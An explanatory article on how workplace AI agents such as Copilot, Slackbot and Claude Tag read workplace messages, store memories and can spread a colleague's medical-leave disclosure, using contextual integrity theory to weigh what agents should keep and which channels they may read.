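# What AI agents remember from workplace messages, mail and meetings

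## How workplace agents read communications and form memories

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools. To prepare someone for a client call, it can search a mailbox, read a chat channel, check a calendar and draft a briefing, choosing each step based on the result of the last. In 2025 and 2026 the main suppliers of office software built such agents into the tools people already used to write to each other at work. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses mail, Teams chats and meeting transcripts. Slackbot and Anthropic's Claude Tag work inside the chat service Slack, and Google and OpenAI sell agents that connect to many of the same sources.

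Most of these products now have memory, meaning they store information in one session and can retrieve it in a later one. A language model can't do this on its own. Milam and Lee (2025), in *Announcing Vertex AI Agent Engine Memory Bank available for everyone in preview*, write that agents without memory treat every interaction as the first, repeat questions and lose track of the user's preferences.

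The other new element is ambient access, which gives an agent standing permission to read communications as they accumulate, without anyone picking the individual items. By contrast, someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot has chosen that contract, has probably read it, and knows that the chatbot received only that document. Vendors present ambient access as the main attraction. In a June 2026 post on Slackbot's memory, Slack tells customers, "You didn't have to brief it. It was already there." This saves effort, but people wrote those messages to colleagues, and no one first removed what the assistant didn't need.

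How much an agent reads without being asked depends on the product and its settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two modes for an agent in a Slack channel, one in which it responds to every message and one in which it responds only when someone mentions its handle. A mention-only rule limits when an agent responds, but not necessarily what it reads. Claude Tag begins a task when someone types its name, but Anthropic's guide describes a channel-wide session that also reads top-level messages. That session stops once about 100 of them have arrived since Claude last posted there. Slackbot updates its memory without a request. According to Slack, it checks a user's conversations for new activity every week.

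### From a message to a memory

Suppose a team lead posts this in a private team channel:

> Dana is on medical leave until March, so Lee takes the Acme renewal.

The team needs the second half of the sentence because somebody has to answer Acme's emails. The first half contains sensitive information about Dana's health, and the word "so" makes it the explanation for the second. "Until March" belongs to both halves, since Lee learns from it when the cover ends and everyone else learns how long Dana expects to be off.

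At this point the message is an ordinary item in the chat system. Its audience, the people entitled to see it, is the channel's members. Then Lee's manager asks the agent who is handling Acme. The system cannot give the model every message in the company, so it selects some, a step called retrieval. Simple search matches keywords. Copilot also uses a semantic index, which *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) describes as retrieving by meaning and returning a bounded set of candidates. A question about who is away could therefore find the Dana message even though it doesn't contain the word "away". The system usually selects messages by relevance to the request, and a message that short tends to be retrieved whole, so a question about Acme also brings in the medical leave.

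The selected items go into the context, which is the text the model receives for one call: its instructions, recent messages, retrieved items and anything from memory. The model has no other information about Dana and Acme, and the selection can have gaps. According to Anthropic's guide, when someone mentions Claude partway through a Slack thread, the model receives only a window of the thread's messages. If a colleague wrote further up that Dana would be back early, that correction may fall outside the window.

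An agent's answer is a new message with its own audience. Claude Tag posts its result in the thread where the question was asked, so the whole channel can read it. On request, it can also post a summary in another public channel it belongs to. Anyone who copies the team lead's sentence "Lee is covering Acme while Dana is on medical leave" into an email to the client shares it much more widely than the team lead intended.

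While an agent works, a session transcript records what it reads and writes. Anthropic keeps everything Claude read and said in a thread so that the session can resume when somebody replies. Deleting a message in Slack does not remove it from that transcript. Access to these records varies by vendor. Anthropic gives administrators no page or export showing the individual messages people send to Claude, while OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes a compliance interface that gives administrators traces of every run of every agent.

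A saved note keeps only some of what a transcript would record. Anthropic describes Claude Tag's memory as "a curated note, not a transcript". People in the channel can add an entry by telling Claude to remember something, and Claude also saves facts on its own initiative, such as decisions made in the channel. Handing the Acme renewal to Lee is one such decision. The note might read "Lee owns the Acme renewal until March", or it might also include the reason. Unless someone has told the model whether to include reasons, it decides when it writes the note, probably without anyone watching.

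Derived memory consists of summaries, profiles and inferred facts that the system produces from source messages. The clearest example is the feature described in Microsoft's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), which uses a language model to summarise a person's emails, chats and meeting transcripts into key highlights. Microsoft planned to use these highlights first for questions about people. It warns that the summaries may occasionally be inaccurate, and links to the sources so that the user can check them. If such a system combined the Dana message with a declined meeting in January and an email about a phased return, it could produce an account of Dana's absence that no single message contained. Combining scattered items makes the feature useful, but it also means that checking each source message for sensitive content would not be enough to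 predict what the memory will hold.

The last step is another retrieval. In April, a new colleague asks for the history of the Acme account. The system finds the note and places it in the context, and the model writes an answer for someone who was never in the private channel. Whether this can happen depends on how the product divides its memory, and some products divide it very little. Runbear, which supplies workplace agents, documents a "classic" type that can recall all of the agent's earlier conversations and does not separate personal from shared memory.

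### Memory is stored text

None of these steps changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which are the same for every customer and every request. The agent's "memory" of Dana is text in a database, a file or a mailbox, which the system copies into the context when it seems relevant. If that text is removed, the model has no information about Dana when it produces the next answer.

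Microsoft stores Copilot's saved memories, and details that Copilot inferred from chat history, in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox, under the same item class as address-book contacts. Claude Tag's notes are memory files that an owner of the organisation's account can open and edit. Storing memories is separate from training models on them. Microsoft states that it does not train its foundation models on stored Copilot interactions, and OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. These policies address the concern that one company's secrets will surface in another company's chatbot, but they don't affect whether a colleague learns about Dana's leave.

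Because memory is text, an organisation can in principle list it, correct it, attach permissions to it and delete it. These are all far harder to do with a fact that a model absorbed in training. In practice, the tools vary. Administrators of Microsoft Copilot can search and delete users' memories, but they cannot restrict what kinds of information Copilot adds, and the audit log does not record memory actions. OpenAI's logs for workspace agents record each time an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory, which would make it much easier for an investigator to establish how a client learned of Dana's leave.

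### A personal assistant for each employee

Designers of workplace agents have to decide whose permissions an agent uses to read communications, and which principals share a memory. A principal is a person or agent that can write to the memory or make requests of it. Designers of current products have made these choices in three broad ways.

In the first, the agent belongs to one employee, reads what that employee may read, and keeps a memory for that employee alone. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the largest example. Microsoft commits it to the organisation's existing permissions and sensitivity labels. Its memory arrived in stages, on a timetable that slipped more than once:

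- Microsoft announced Copilot Memory on 14 July 2025, on by default. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (2025) points out that the announcement promised general availability that month while the notice to administrators gave September.
- Communication memory, the summarising of mail, chats and meetings, began its rollout in September 2025. Microsoft now expects to finish at the end of December 2026.
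- For memory drawn from a user's chats with Copilot itself, Microsoft (2025) scheduled a preview for November 2025 and later moved general availability to mid-September 2026.
- A further version, drawing on activity across the Microsoft 365 apps, was still in development in May 2026, when Microsoft (2026) last updated its roadmap entry.

Google's counterpart is Gemini Enterprise, which Google renamed from Agentspace on 9 October 2025, according to Winks (2026) in *Gemini Enterprise (Formerly Agentspace)*. It builds a personal memory and, once the user connects the relevant applications, draws on email, calendar and documents. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* gives examples of what this memory might hold: a colleague, Roberto Moreno, reviews all proposals for one project; the user is working on public speaking this quarter; and the user likes coffee. These entries are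 harmless, but the first is about someone other than the user. Administrators can switch the feature off for everyone. Individual users can disconnect sources and delete entries, but they cannot disable the core memory.

Slack (2026) presents Slackbot as a personal agent that can see only what its user can see. The announcement is dated March but describes a rollout through January and February. Slackbot sorts what it learns into preferences, such as a concise writing style, and topics, such as a current project. It can also import a person's memory from ChatGPT or Claude, so facts recorded by those products can turn up in Slackbot.

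Vendors describe these memories as private, but that means private to the person who holds them, even when they are about someone else. If twelve people belong to the team channel and each has a personal assistant that summarises it, there may be twelve private records that mention Dana's leave, and Dana can open at most one of them.

### A shared agent with its own identity

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched on 23 June 2026 (*Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026), works the second way. It is in public beta, and its behaviour may change before general availability, according to Anthropic's settings guide. One Claude serves everyone in a channel. It acts through service accounts that an administrator provides, so its access depends on the channel, not on who is asking. In the previous Claude app for Slack, each person linked their own account and the app had no memory, according to Anthropic's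 glossary.

Memory is also organized by place. Each channel has its own notes, which anyone in the channel can read and correct. Workspace notes are meant for things like company-wide conventions. Claude reads them in every channel and can add to them from any public channel, but not from a private one. A note about the Dana message, which the team lead posted in a private channel, would therefore stay with the team. If the team lead had posted it in a public channel, the note could have gone into either the channel's notes or the workspace notes. Each direct message conversation has its own notes.

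The launch announcement promised that memories would stay within the channels that administrators defined, and that an agent set up for sales would not pass its memories to one set up for engineering. That is now true of channel notes, but a workspace note that Claude saves in a public sales channel is also available in engineering's channels if both are in the same workspace.

The rules also changed within a few months. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, the workspace shared memory from public channels automatically, and a private channel that became public left its old memory behind. By October, ordinary notes from a public channel stayed in that channel, which is stricter. But a private channel's notes now stay with it when it goes public, and Claude keeps using them. The second change matters more for the Dana message. A team that opens its channel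 to the whole company in February would also open the notes, while an administrator who had learned the rules in July would expect them to be left behind.

OpenAI's workspace agents span the first two arrangements. OpenAI released them as a research preview on 22 April 2026, and *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) now lists them as generally available. A team builds an agent once and uses it either in ChatGPT, where memory is separate for each user, or in Slack, where it is separate for each channel. OpenAI does not cross-reference the ChatGPT and Slack memories. In ChatGPT, the agent can reach other systems through the connections of the person running it, if the app supports that. In Slack, it relies on a shared connection, because Slack cannot pause the work while each person signs in. OpenAI warns that a builder who sets up that connection with a personal account may expose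 the account's data to everybody who can call the agent. So even when a channel's memory is kept separate, the agent could still answer questions using one employee's inbox.

### A company-wide index or "company brain"

The third arrangement starts from the whole organisation and covers two designs that are easy to confuse. One is an index that makes the company's documents and messages searchable together but keeps each item's permissions, so two people typing the same question can get different results. Microsoft's semantic index works like this. Glean, a company-wide search product, adds personal memory. Glean's *Configure memory settings* describes a system that learns from each user's chats and work activity, consolidates the results daily, and stores them separately for each user, without sharing them between users. A company can therefore have shared search without pooling what the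 system remembers from each person's work.

The other design, which start-ups sell as a "company brain", pools the memory. The term spread in 2026. Slite, which sells a product in this market, traces it in *What is a Company Brain?* partly to the start-up investor Y Combinator, which put the idea on its Summer 2026 list of companies it wanted founders to build. Y Combinator's *Memory Store* announces one such product, which gathers insights from a team's Slack, Gmail and meeting notes into a single memory open to every team member and agent. Hyper, another start-up on Y Combinator's launch pages, extracts information from documents, calendar invitations, email and Slack, then uses agents to combine it and remove duplicates. The agent in supermemory's *Introducing Company Brain* draws on shared company memory and joins Slack conversations unprompted when it has something to add.

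Pooling helps because the person who needs to know about Acme is often outside the channel where the team settled the matter, and would not know whom to ask. But suppose the system merges the Dana message with a public list of account owners into one entry saying that Lee has Acme until March because Dana is on leave. The two sources had different audiences, so the merged entry has no obvious audience unless the system stored a record of where each part came from and applies that record later.

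Here is where a note about the Dana message could end up under each arrangement, assuming the system saves one:

| Arrangement | Where the note sits | Whose later request can bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant (Copilot, Gemini Enterprise, Slackbot) | A separate copy for each employee whose assistant recorded it | That employee's |
| Shared agent in the private channel (Claude Tag, or an OpenAI agent in Slack) | The memory for that channel | Anyone's in the channel, including people who join later |
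| Claude Tag, if the lead had posted in a public channel | The channel's notes or the workspace notes | Anyone's in the channel; for workspace notes, anyone's in any channel of the workspace |
| Company brain (Memory Store) | One store for the company | Any team member's or agent's |

### Four decisions about one message

Whoever deploys one of these agents has to decide what it may read, what it may keep, who may see that information, and when to delete it. Often the vendor has already made these choices through default settings. Memory is on by default in Copilot, Slackbot, Gemini Enterprise and Glean, so these agents will form memories even if an organisation never discusses whether they should. OpenAI was more cautious with its workspace agents, which were off at launch for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them.

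For the Dana message, someone must first decide whether the agent should be able to read a private team channel. Keeping it out protects Dana completely, but then the agent can't say who owns the Acme renewal. If the agent does read the channel, someone must decide what it keeps. Storing "Lee owns the Acme renewal until March" would be enough for nearly every later request. It also comes closer to contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Whom the agent shows that sentence to is a separate decision, because it may be fine to show Lee, questionable to show a colleague in another department and wrong to show the client.

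When Dana returns in March, the note is out of date, and the reason for the leave, if the agent kept it, no longer helps anyone do their job. By then the sentence may exist in the original message, a transcript, a channel note and several people's summaries. Deleting the original message does not reliably delete the other copies.

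## Deciding what an agent should keep

A note that reads "Lee owns the Acme renewal until March" leaves out Dana's health, and most people would probably agree that it should. The reason is harder to state as a rule that also settles less obvious cases. Treating health information as always secret would stop Dana's own manager from learning about the leave, while a rule that colleagues may reuse anything posted at work would let the agent tell the client about it.

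Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity for cases like this, where neither secrecy nor openness works as a default. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) discusses closed-circuit television, shopper cards and other monitoring of people in public. Older theories of privacy were hard to apply there because so little of the information was secret. Nissenbaum's alternative ties privacy to the norms of each social setting. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in that setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of medicine, where patients properly share details of their physical condition but not of their salary. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next. For example, a team might be glad to hear why Dana is away but object if the reason reached a client.

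### Five parameters and a presumption

In the 2009 book *Privacy in Context*, extracts from which the US research-network consortium Internet2 has put online, Nissenbaum describes a flow of personal information by five parameters:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a job assignment
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent, need or legal compulsion

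The people in a flow count by their roles. What matters about Lee is that Lee is covering Dana's accounts.

Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that a description is ambiguous unless all five parameters have a value. The paper's example is a video camera in a public place, which changes a transmission principle, reciprocity. People in the street can see the passers-by who see them, but they can't see who is watching the footage. The camera's defenders leave this out when they point out that any passer-by could already see the people it films. An agent that reads a team channel makes a similar change, because Dana can look up who belongs to the channel but not who will ask the agent about it in April.

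Norms here are the rules, written or unwritten, that people in a setting already follow. For instance, coworkers tend not to ask about each other's salaries, even when they are friends. Nissenbaum calls a new practice that breaks an established norm a prima facie violation, meaning that it is presumed wrong unless someone can justify it. If the presumption were final, almost every new technology would be wrong under the theory. To overturn the presumption, someone has to show that the new information flow does better than the old one on three counts: the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting.

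The test is distinctive because it considers the purposes of the setting. Doctors depart from strict confidentiality when they report certain infectious diseases to public health officials, but this is acceptable because it serves the purpose of health care. Reporting patients' conditions to employers would work against that purpose, since patients who feared it might lie to their doctors or stay away. Something similar probably holds in an office. A team lead can plan cover well only if people are willing to say roughly why they will be away and for how long. If an agent starts including reasons for leave in its answers, people will give vaguer ones, which will hurt the employer as well as Dana.

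Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum formalized the theory in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). They wrote norms in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software could check a history of messages against them. Order matters, for example, in a US health-privacy rule that Nissenbaum quotes, which allows a health provider to disclose psychotherapy notes to a patient only with the psychiatrist's prior approval. The rule has a sender (the provider), a recipient who is also the subject (the patient), an information type (the notes) and a transmission principle (the prior approval). A rule for an agent could take the same form, allowing it to tell someone the reason for Dana's absence only if Dana has already agreed to that person knowing.

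### One message, four recipients

The team lead's post was itself a flow, from the team lead to the channel's members. It was about Dana and Lee, and it contained a job assignment, dates and a health matter. The transmission principle is the doubtful part, because the message doesn't show whether Dana agreed to the team knowing that the leave was medical. If Dana told the team lead in confidence, the post broke a norm before any agent read it, and every later copy breaks it again.

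When the agent passes the information on, it becomes the sender. The subjects and the available information types stay the same, so the judgement depends on the recipient and the condition:

| Recipient | Condition on which colleagues would normally share this | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate | The team needs it to plan its work | Lee has Acme; Dana is away until March | The medical reason, unless Dana is content for the team to know |
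| Dana's manager | The manager arranges cover and Dana's return | All of it, for that purpose | The medical reason, when the manager is writing an appraisal |
| A colleague in another department | The colleague needs the right contact | Lee has Acme; perhaps that Dana is away | The medical reason |
| The client | The company tells customers who looks after them | Lee is the contact for the renewal | Dana's dates and the reason |

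These are guesses about an ordinary office, and a close-knit team of six might fill in the top row differently. The manager's row also shows a gap in the theory. The manager receives the same fact about the same subject in both cases, but using it is acceptable for planning cover and not for an appraisal. Anupam Datta, who worked on the formal version, has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, and in 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded" that it might be necessary. The case looks strong for agents, because a manager can ask the same assistant for a cover plan in the morning and a draft appraisal in the afternoon.

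### The recipient is unknown when the agent saves a fact

When an agent saves a fact for later, nobody yet knows who will receive it or on what condition. These are two of Nissenbaum's five parameters, and her standard requires all five, so the flow can't be judged yet. Someone could in principle fill in all five when the agent answers a question, because the recipient is the person asking.

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It describes memory as a change in the transmission principle, because something a person mentioned once, for one task, becomes available to every later task. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things in the morning. From then on, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed,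 it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver would be there. When the interviewer suggested a control on each message for whether the assistant should remember it, the participant objected that nobody could define in advance when a fact would be relevant. The researchers agree, and hold that whether it is appropriate to use a remembered fact depends on the later conversation.

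When a memory's future recipient is unknown, some products narrow the possibilities by tying the memory to a place, as Claude Tag does with its channel notes. This helps, but Nissenbaum warns against treating contexts as places, because a context consists of roles, activities and purposes. One sentence in the team's private channel contained both a job assignment and a health disclosure, and restricting memory to that channel can't separate them.

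Derived memory complicates the decision further because it can hold a fact that no single message contained. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that govern the original data are enough to govern what someone infers from it. In the 1980s, US officials could identify people committing fraud by matching a list of welfare recipients against a list of federal employees, though neither list revealed any fraud by itself. An agent that pieces together Dana's absence does the same on a small scale, so whoever decides what to keep has to look at the sentence the system proposes to store.

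### A procedure for keeping or discarding

An organisation that doesn't know the recipient can still decide what the agent should save by choosing which later uses it wants to support.

The first step is to split the message into separate facts. The Dana message contains four: Lee has the Acme renewal, Lee's cover ends in March, Dana is away until March, and the absence is medical. A model that summarises the whole message will tend to keep the "so" that joins them. Splitting them makes it possible to keep one fact without the others.

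The next step is to name the later uses that would be appropriate, specifically enough that someone could disagree. "Send questions about Acme to the right person" is specific enough, but "give the agent better context" is not, because any fact would serve it. Three possible uses of this message are routing Acme questions, handing the account back in March, and not booking Dana into meetings in February.

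The agent should then keep only what those uses need. Routing needs Lee's name, and the handover needs the end date. Scheduling needs Dana's dates, but the calendar probably shows them already, and a second copy would be out of date if Dana came back early. None of the three needs the medical reason. A simple check is to remove a fact and see whether the answer to any of the named questions gets worse.

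When an agent is unsure whether to keep a fact, it should leave it out, because saving a fact unnecessarily is harder to undo than missing a useful one. If the agent misses something useful, the original message is usually still in the channel, and the agent can find it again for someone entitled to read it. A fact saved unnecessarily can spread into notes, summaries and answers to other people. One person whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed took the same view about keeping business and personal assistants apart, and would rather correct an assistant that didn't know something than untangle information that had already mixed.

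Finally, store the conditions together with the fact. For the Acme note, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | Lee owns the Acme renewal |
| Subject | Lee |
| Source | The team lead's post in the private team channel, with its date |
| May go to | Anyone in the company who works with Acme; the client, as a contact name |
| Use | Directing questions about the renewal |
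| Ends | When Dana takes the account back, or on 31 March unless someone renews it |

The "may go to" line includes people outside the private channel. The company wants this so that other departments know whom to ask, but it means the agent is releasing information from a private channel. The team lead should approve that line, and so should Dana if the fact is about Dana. Unless software checks the conditions before the fact reaches the model, they work only if the model obeys them.

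Nobody is going to do this by hand for every message, so a more realistic plan is to write a rule for each common kind of item (handovers, decisions, deadlines, people's working preferences) and give the rules to the model that writes the notes. For a handover, the rule might be to record the new owner, the task and the end date, but never the reason. How far an organisation can do this depends on the product. Copilot's administrators, for example, have no such control. The easiest fix is to leave the reason out of the original message. The team lead could have written only "Lee has the Acme renewal until March".

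### The simpler alternatives

The procedure takes work, and there are four easier policies that an organisation might reasonably prefer.

An agent could keep everything and filter later. At retrieval, the filter can take into account who is asking and why, which wasn't possible when the agent saved the fact. Keeping everything also avoids discarding something that turns out to matter. But this approach depends on a reliable filter, and in many products the filter is the model's own judgement. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored facts about a user along with a question from another area of life. Irrelevant facts distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases. The benchmark used cases selected because they had tripped up other models, so the everyday rate is probably lower. Relying on the filter would still be too risky for Dana's medical leave, because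 mentioning it to a client even once could harm her.

An agent could keep nothing. One person in the disability interviews chooses this, using ChatGPT without an account and explaining the same needs again each session. But keeping nothing is harder on some people than others. Seven of the 12 interviewees welcomed an assistant that remembered disability or bodily information, and the researchers regard memory as an accessibility feature for people who type slowly. Keeping nothing also protects Dana less than it seems to, because an agent with ambient access can still retrieve the original message and repeat it.

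Saving only what someone explicitly asks for would let a person make each decision, but it would also remove most of what memory now contains. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and it had stored health-related information about 35% of the users. Of the eight interviewees who discussed a control on each message, four didn't want it, and one of them explained that they didn't notice when the assistant saved things anyway. At work, the person who says "remember this" is often not the person the information is about. Under this rule, the team lead could still explicitly ask the agent to save the whole sentence about Dana.

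A ban on categories such as health is the easiest policy to explain and audit, but it can miss sensitive information and delete useful information. "Dana is away until March and comes back on reduced hours" contains no medical term, but most readers would infer a health problem. The ban could also delete details that people want colleagues' tools to remember, such as the fact that someone uses a screen reader and needs the slides in advance. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 interviewees first described an instruction of this kind rather than a diagnosis. In her theory of contextual integrity, Nissenbaum rejects judgements based on information type alone, although she accepts that sorting information into two categories with different constraints can make sense in a carefully defined setting.

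An agent could sensibly use the procedure for ordinary work facts, with a ban on keeping diagnoses and reasons for leave as a backstop. An explicit request from the person concerned could override the ban. That would let Dana ask the agent to remember an access need without letting the team lead make the same kind of request about Dana's health.

### Who gets to say what the norms are

All of this assumes that an office has norms to consult. *Trojan Horse*, a law article about what would happen if judges adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule, collects earlier objections to the theory. Rule argued that it is too ambiguous to give determinate results. McDonald and Forte concluded that it would further marginalise vulnerable people, and Richards described it as a manipulable "theory of creepy".

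The table of four recipients shows the ambiguity, since two reasonable managers could disagree about whether a teammate should hear that Dana's leave is medical. The five parameters won't settle that disagreement, but they narrow it to one recipient and one fact, which is more than asking "is this sensitive?" does.

The more serious difficulty in a workplace is the employer's power. The employer writes the communications policy, buys the agent and sets its defaults. Once the agent has read every channel for two years, the employer can say that everyone expects it to, and a theory that favours established norms will then favour letting it continue. Nissenbaum has considered the general criticism that practices become established because powerful people like them. In reply, she hopes that careful evaluation is as likely as anything else to expose unfair conventions. That is not very reassuring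 when the employer that bought the agent also does the evaluation.

A better reply within the theory is that neither a policy nor a law is automatically a norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Similarly, a line in the staff handbook that permits the agent to read all channels doesn't show that staff regard its later disclosures as appropriate. Someone has to find out whether they do, and then ask who gains and who loses. Naming the uses in writing helps a little, because employees can object to uses they know about.

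Another objection is that nobody has had time to form norms about agents, but the theory allows for this. privaci.info's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* lists three possible results of an analysis: a flow conforms to a norm, breaches one, or falls into a "lacuna" that no norm yet covers. In a lacuna, the analyst considers interests, values and purposes directly. Nissenbaum has also dropped the requirement to compare a new practice with an older one, because she found too many new practices with no clear precedent.

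It isn't obvious who the recipient is when someone talks to an agent. Six of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed found it freer or easier to disclose things to an assistant than to a person. They were thinking of the assistant itself, which doesn't judge. Three disclosed less, thinking of the company that stores the data. At work, the employer and any colleague who shares the memory may also see what was said. Someone who writes to an agent in a team channel could easily have only one of these recipients in mind.

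Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise how researchers use contextual integrity. They reviewed nine works that apply it to language models and judged that eight had abandoned its basic definition of privacy as appropriate flow. Those works measured leaks of sensitive data, data minimisation (sharing as little as possible) or compliance with statutes, and called the result contextual integrity. The keep-or-discard procedure invites the same criticism, since "keep only what serves the named uses" looks a lot like minimisation. It differs from minimisation if the organisation chooses the uses by asking which later flows would be appropriate, because the procedure can then require it to keep something, such as Dana's request for slides in advance. The criticism is fair if the organisation chooses whatever uses are convenient and then discards what doesn't serve them.

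*A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) finds a related weakness in studies of people. Nissenbaum's method has nine steps. In the first five, the analyst describes the practice and identifies where it departs from existing norms. In the last four, the analyst evaluates the practice and makes a recommendation. Researchers who use the method to analyse data mostly run surveys and stop at the description. A company could make the same mistake by finding out what staff are used to and treating that as what they should accept.

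### Asking people which flows are appropriate

Researchers usually measure these norms with factorial vignettes, a method that Kirsten Martin adapted to contextual integrity. Each participant reads a series of short scenarios in which details such as the recipient and the information type change at random, and rates each one. With enough ratings, researchers can estimate how much each detail affects the ratings. Nissenbaum reports that two large vignette studies she did with Martin found that people are sensitive to all five parameters.

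*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment that suggests a different conclusion. In it, 300 US ChatGPT users each rated 30 scenarios, 9,000 in total, for appropriateness and concern. In each scenario, someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation or a university researcher. Of the seven factors that varied, three made a significant difference: whether the participant had given informed consent, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether someone had removed identifying details. The purpose, type of content, country and recipient made no detectable difference, even when the recipients compared were a hospital and a big technology company.

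This finding is probably weak evidence against having an agent treat a teammate and a client differently. None of the study's scenarios involved a colleague. Every recipient was an organisation or a university researcher outside the conversation, and the paper suggests that participants may have found all such sharing objectionable, whoever received it. The participants were also judging the use of their own conversations with an agent, while Dana never spoke to the agent. The weight they put on consent does seem to apply here, and consent is the condition most often missing when an agent reads a channel.

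Tran and colleagues also found that participants, on average, rejected giving a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances, so stated attitudes are an imperfect guide to behaviour. Employees rarely face this choice with a workplace agent, because the employer usually connects the mailbox.

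The disability interviews involved far fewer people but dealt more directly with memory. Participants wanted to know what an assistant had stored and to control how widely it was shared and how long it was kept. When an assistant brought up a stored fact, two participants judged it by whether it was relevant to the current task, and one of those two also wanted the assistant to say where the fact came from and why it was using it. All five who discussed having a visible record of what the assistant stores liked the idea. Participants were mostly experienced users recalling their own assistants, so these counts don't show how common such views are.

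An organisation can gather better evidence about its own norms than either study provides. It could ask the staff whose messages the agent reads to judge a dozen short scenarios, varying the details that matter for the agent's memory: "The agent told [a teammate / another department / the client] that a colleague was [away / on medical leave], after [the colleague agreed / a manager mentioned it in a private channel]." The answers should be anonymous because the employer is asking. They would help to fill in the "may go to" line of a stored fact, but the average answer should not decide that line alone, because most respondents will never have had a medical absence that they wanted to keep quiet.

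## Choosing which channels, mailboxes and meetings an agent may read

Rules about what an agent keeps work only if the model follows them every time it writes a note. Limits on reading are more dependable, because a model can't store or repeat a message it never receives. But they are less precise, since an agent that can't read the private team channel misses messages about the Acme handover as well as those about Dana's medical leave.

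### The user's own permissions

The simplest limit is to let an agent read exactly what its user may read. Copilot and Slackbot work this way. This limit prevents a junior employee from getting an answer drawn from the board's papers. It also takes little extra work, since the organisation has already decided who can open what.

The agent inherits any mistakes in those decisions. If someone in finance once shared a salary spreadsheet through a link that works for the whole company, every employee's assistant can read it. The limit also does little when the user is senior and has wide access, because the assistant can then see a great deal. Briefs (2026), a newsletter, reports that Marc Benioff, chief executive of Slack's owner Salesforce, said on a podcast that Slack's agent reads every direct message and channel to find out what frustrates staff. A newsletter's summary of a podcast is weak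 evidence, and the claim seems to conflict with Slack's own description of Slackbot.

### What changes when an agent can search everything

Letting an agent inherit its user's permissions can reduce privacy, since much information stayed private only because nobody looked at it. Vendors often defend inherited permissions by pointing out that the user could already open anything the agent shows them, which is true but overlooks this loss of privacy.

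Suppose an employee can open 50,000 files, and colleagues shared 50 of them too widely by mistake. If the employee opens 20 files a week, nearly all for their own work, they might never come across one of the 50. An agent can search all 50,000 for every question, and if it searches by meaning, it can find one of the 50 even when the employee doesn't know the file's name or that it exists.

An employee can learn private information about a colleague from an agent without looking for it. Most people would hesitate to open a colleague's personnel file, but asking the agent "What should I know before my meeting with Dana?" could give them the same information. The agent can also combine items that reveal little separately, and its summary may leave out a request in the original email to keep it confidential.

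The organisation should fix its wrong permissions, but that takes a long time in a large company, and correct permissions don't solve the whole problem. Dana's manager may be entitled to every email about the leave and still have no good reason to receive a compiled history of it while writing an appraisal.

Microsoft offers a partial remedy called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot but doesn't cover mailboxes. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends it to every organisation that pays for Copilot.

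Most figures on how much company content is overshared come from firms that sell tools to fix the problem, so an organisation is better off checking its own content. An administrator could sign in with an ordinary employee's permissions, ask the agent about salaries, redundancies and sick leave, and count the answers that reveal information the employee should not be able to see.

### A separate account for the agent

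An organisation can instead give the agent its own account. Method, a financial technology company, set up its agent Mack as it would a new colleague, with an account and access to Slack, GitHub, Notion and other internal tools.

A separate account keeps the agent out of employees' mailboxes unless someone grants it access, and makes its actions easier to tell apart from a person's in the logs. But everyone who can ask the agent a question can use its access. If Mack's account could open the finance folder, an intern in the same channel could ask what was in it. A human colleague with that access would probably notice who was asking. The safest rule is to give the account access only to what everyone who can question the agent is allowed to see.

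Some products use both arrangements. Claude Tag acts through service accounts in channels, but Anthropic says that when someone who has connected a Claude account messages it one-to-one, it uses that person's own account. What it can read can therefore depend on where someone asks.

### Granting channels one at a time

Administrators can switch Claude Tag off everywhere and then turn it on in chosen channels. These settings control only where Claude responds. By default, it can still search every public channel in the workspace, including those nobody has added it to. A separate setting limits the search to channels Claude is in. Anthropic advises most organisations to keep the wider search because answers may otherwise miss context, but a company running a cautious pilot in one channel would probably want the narrower one.

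Private channels are better protected, because search never includes them and Claude joins one only by invitation. If the organisation limits Claude to certain roles, Claude won't act on requests from anyone else in a channel it has joined, but it can still read their posts as context.

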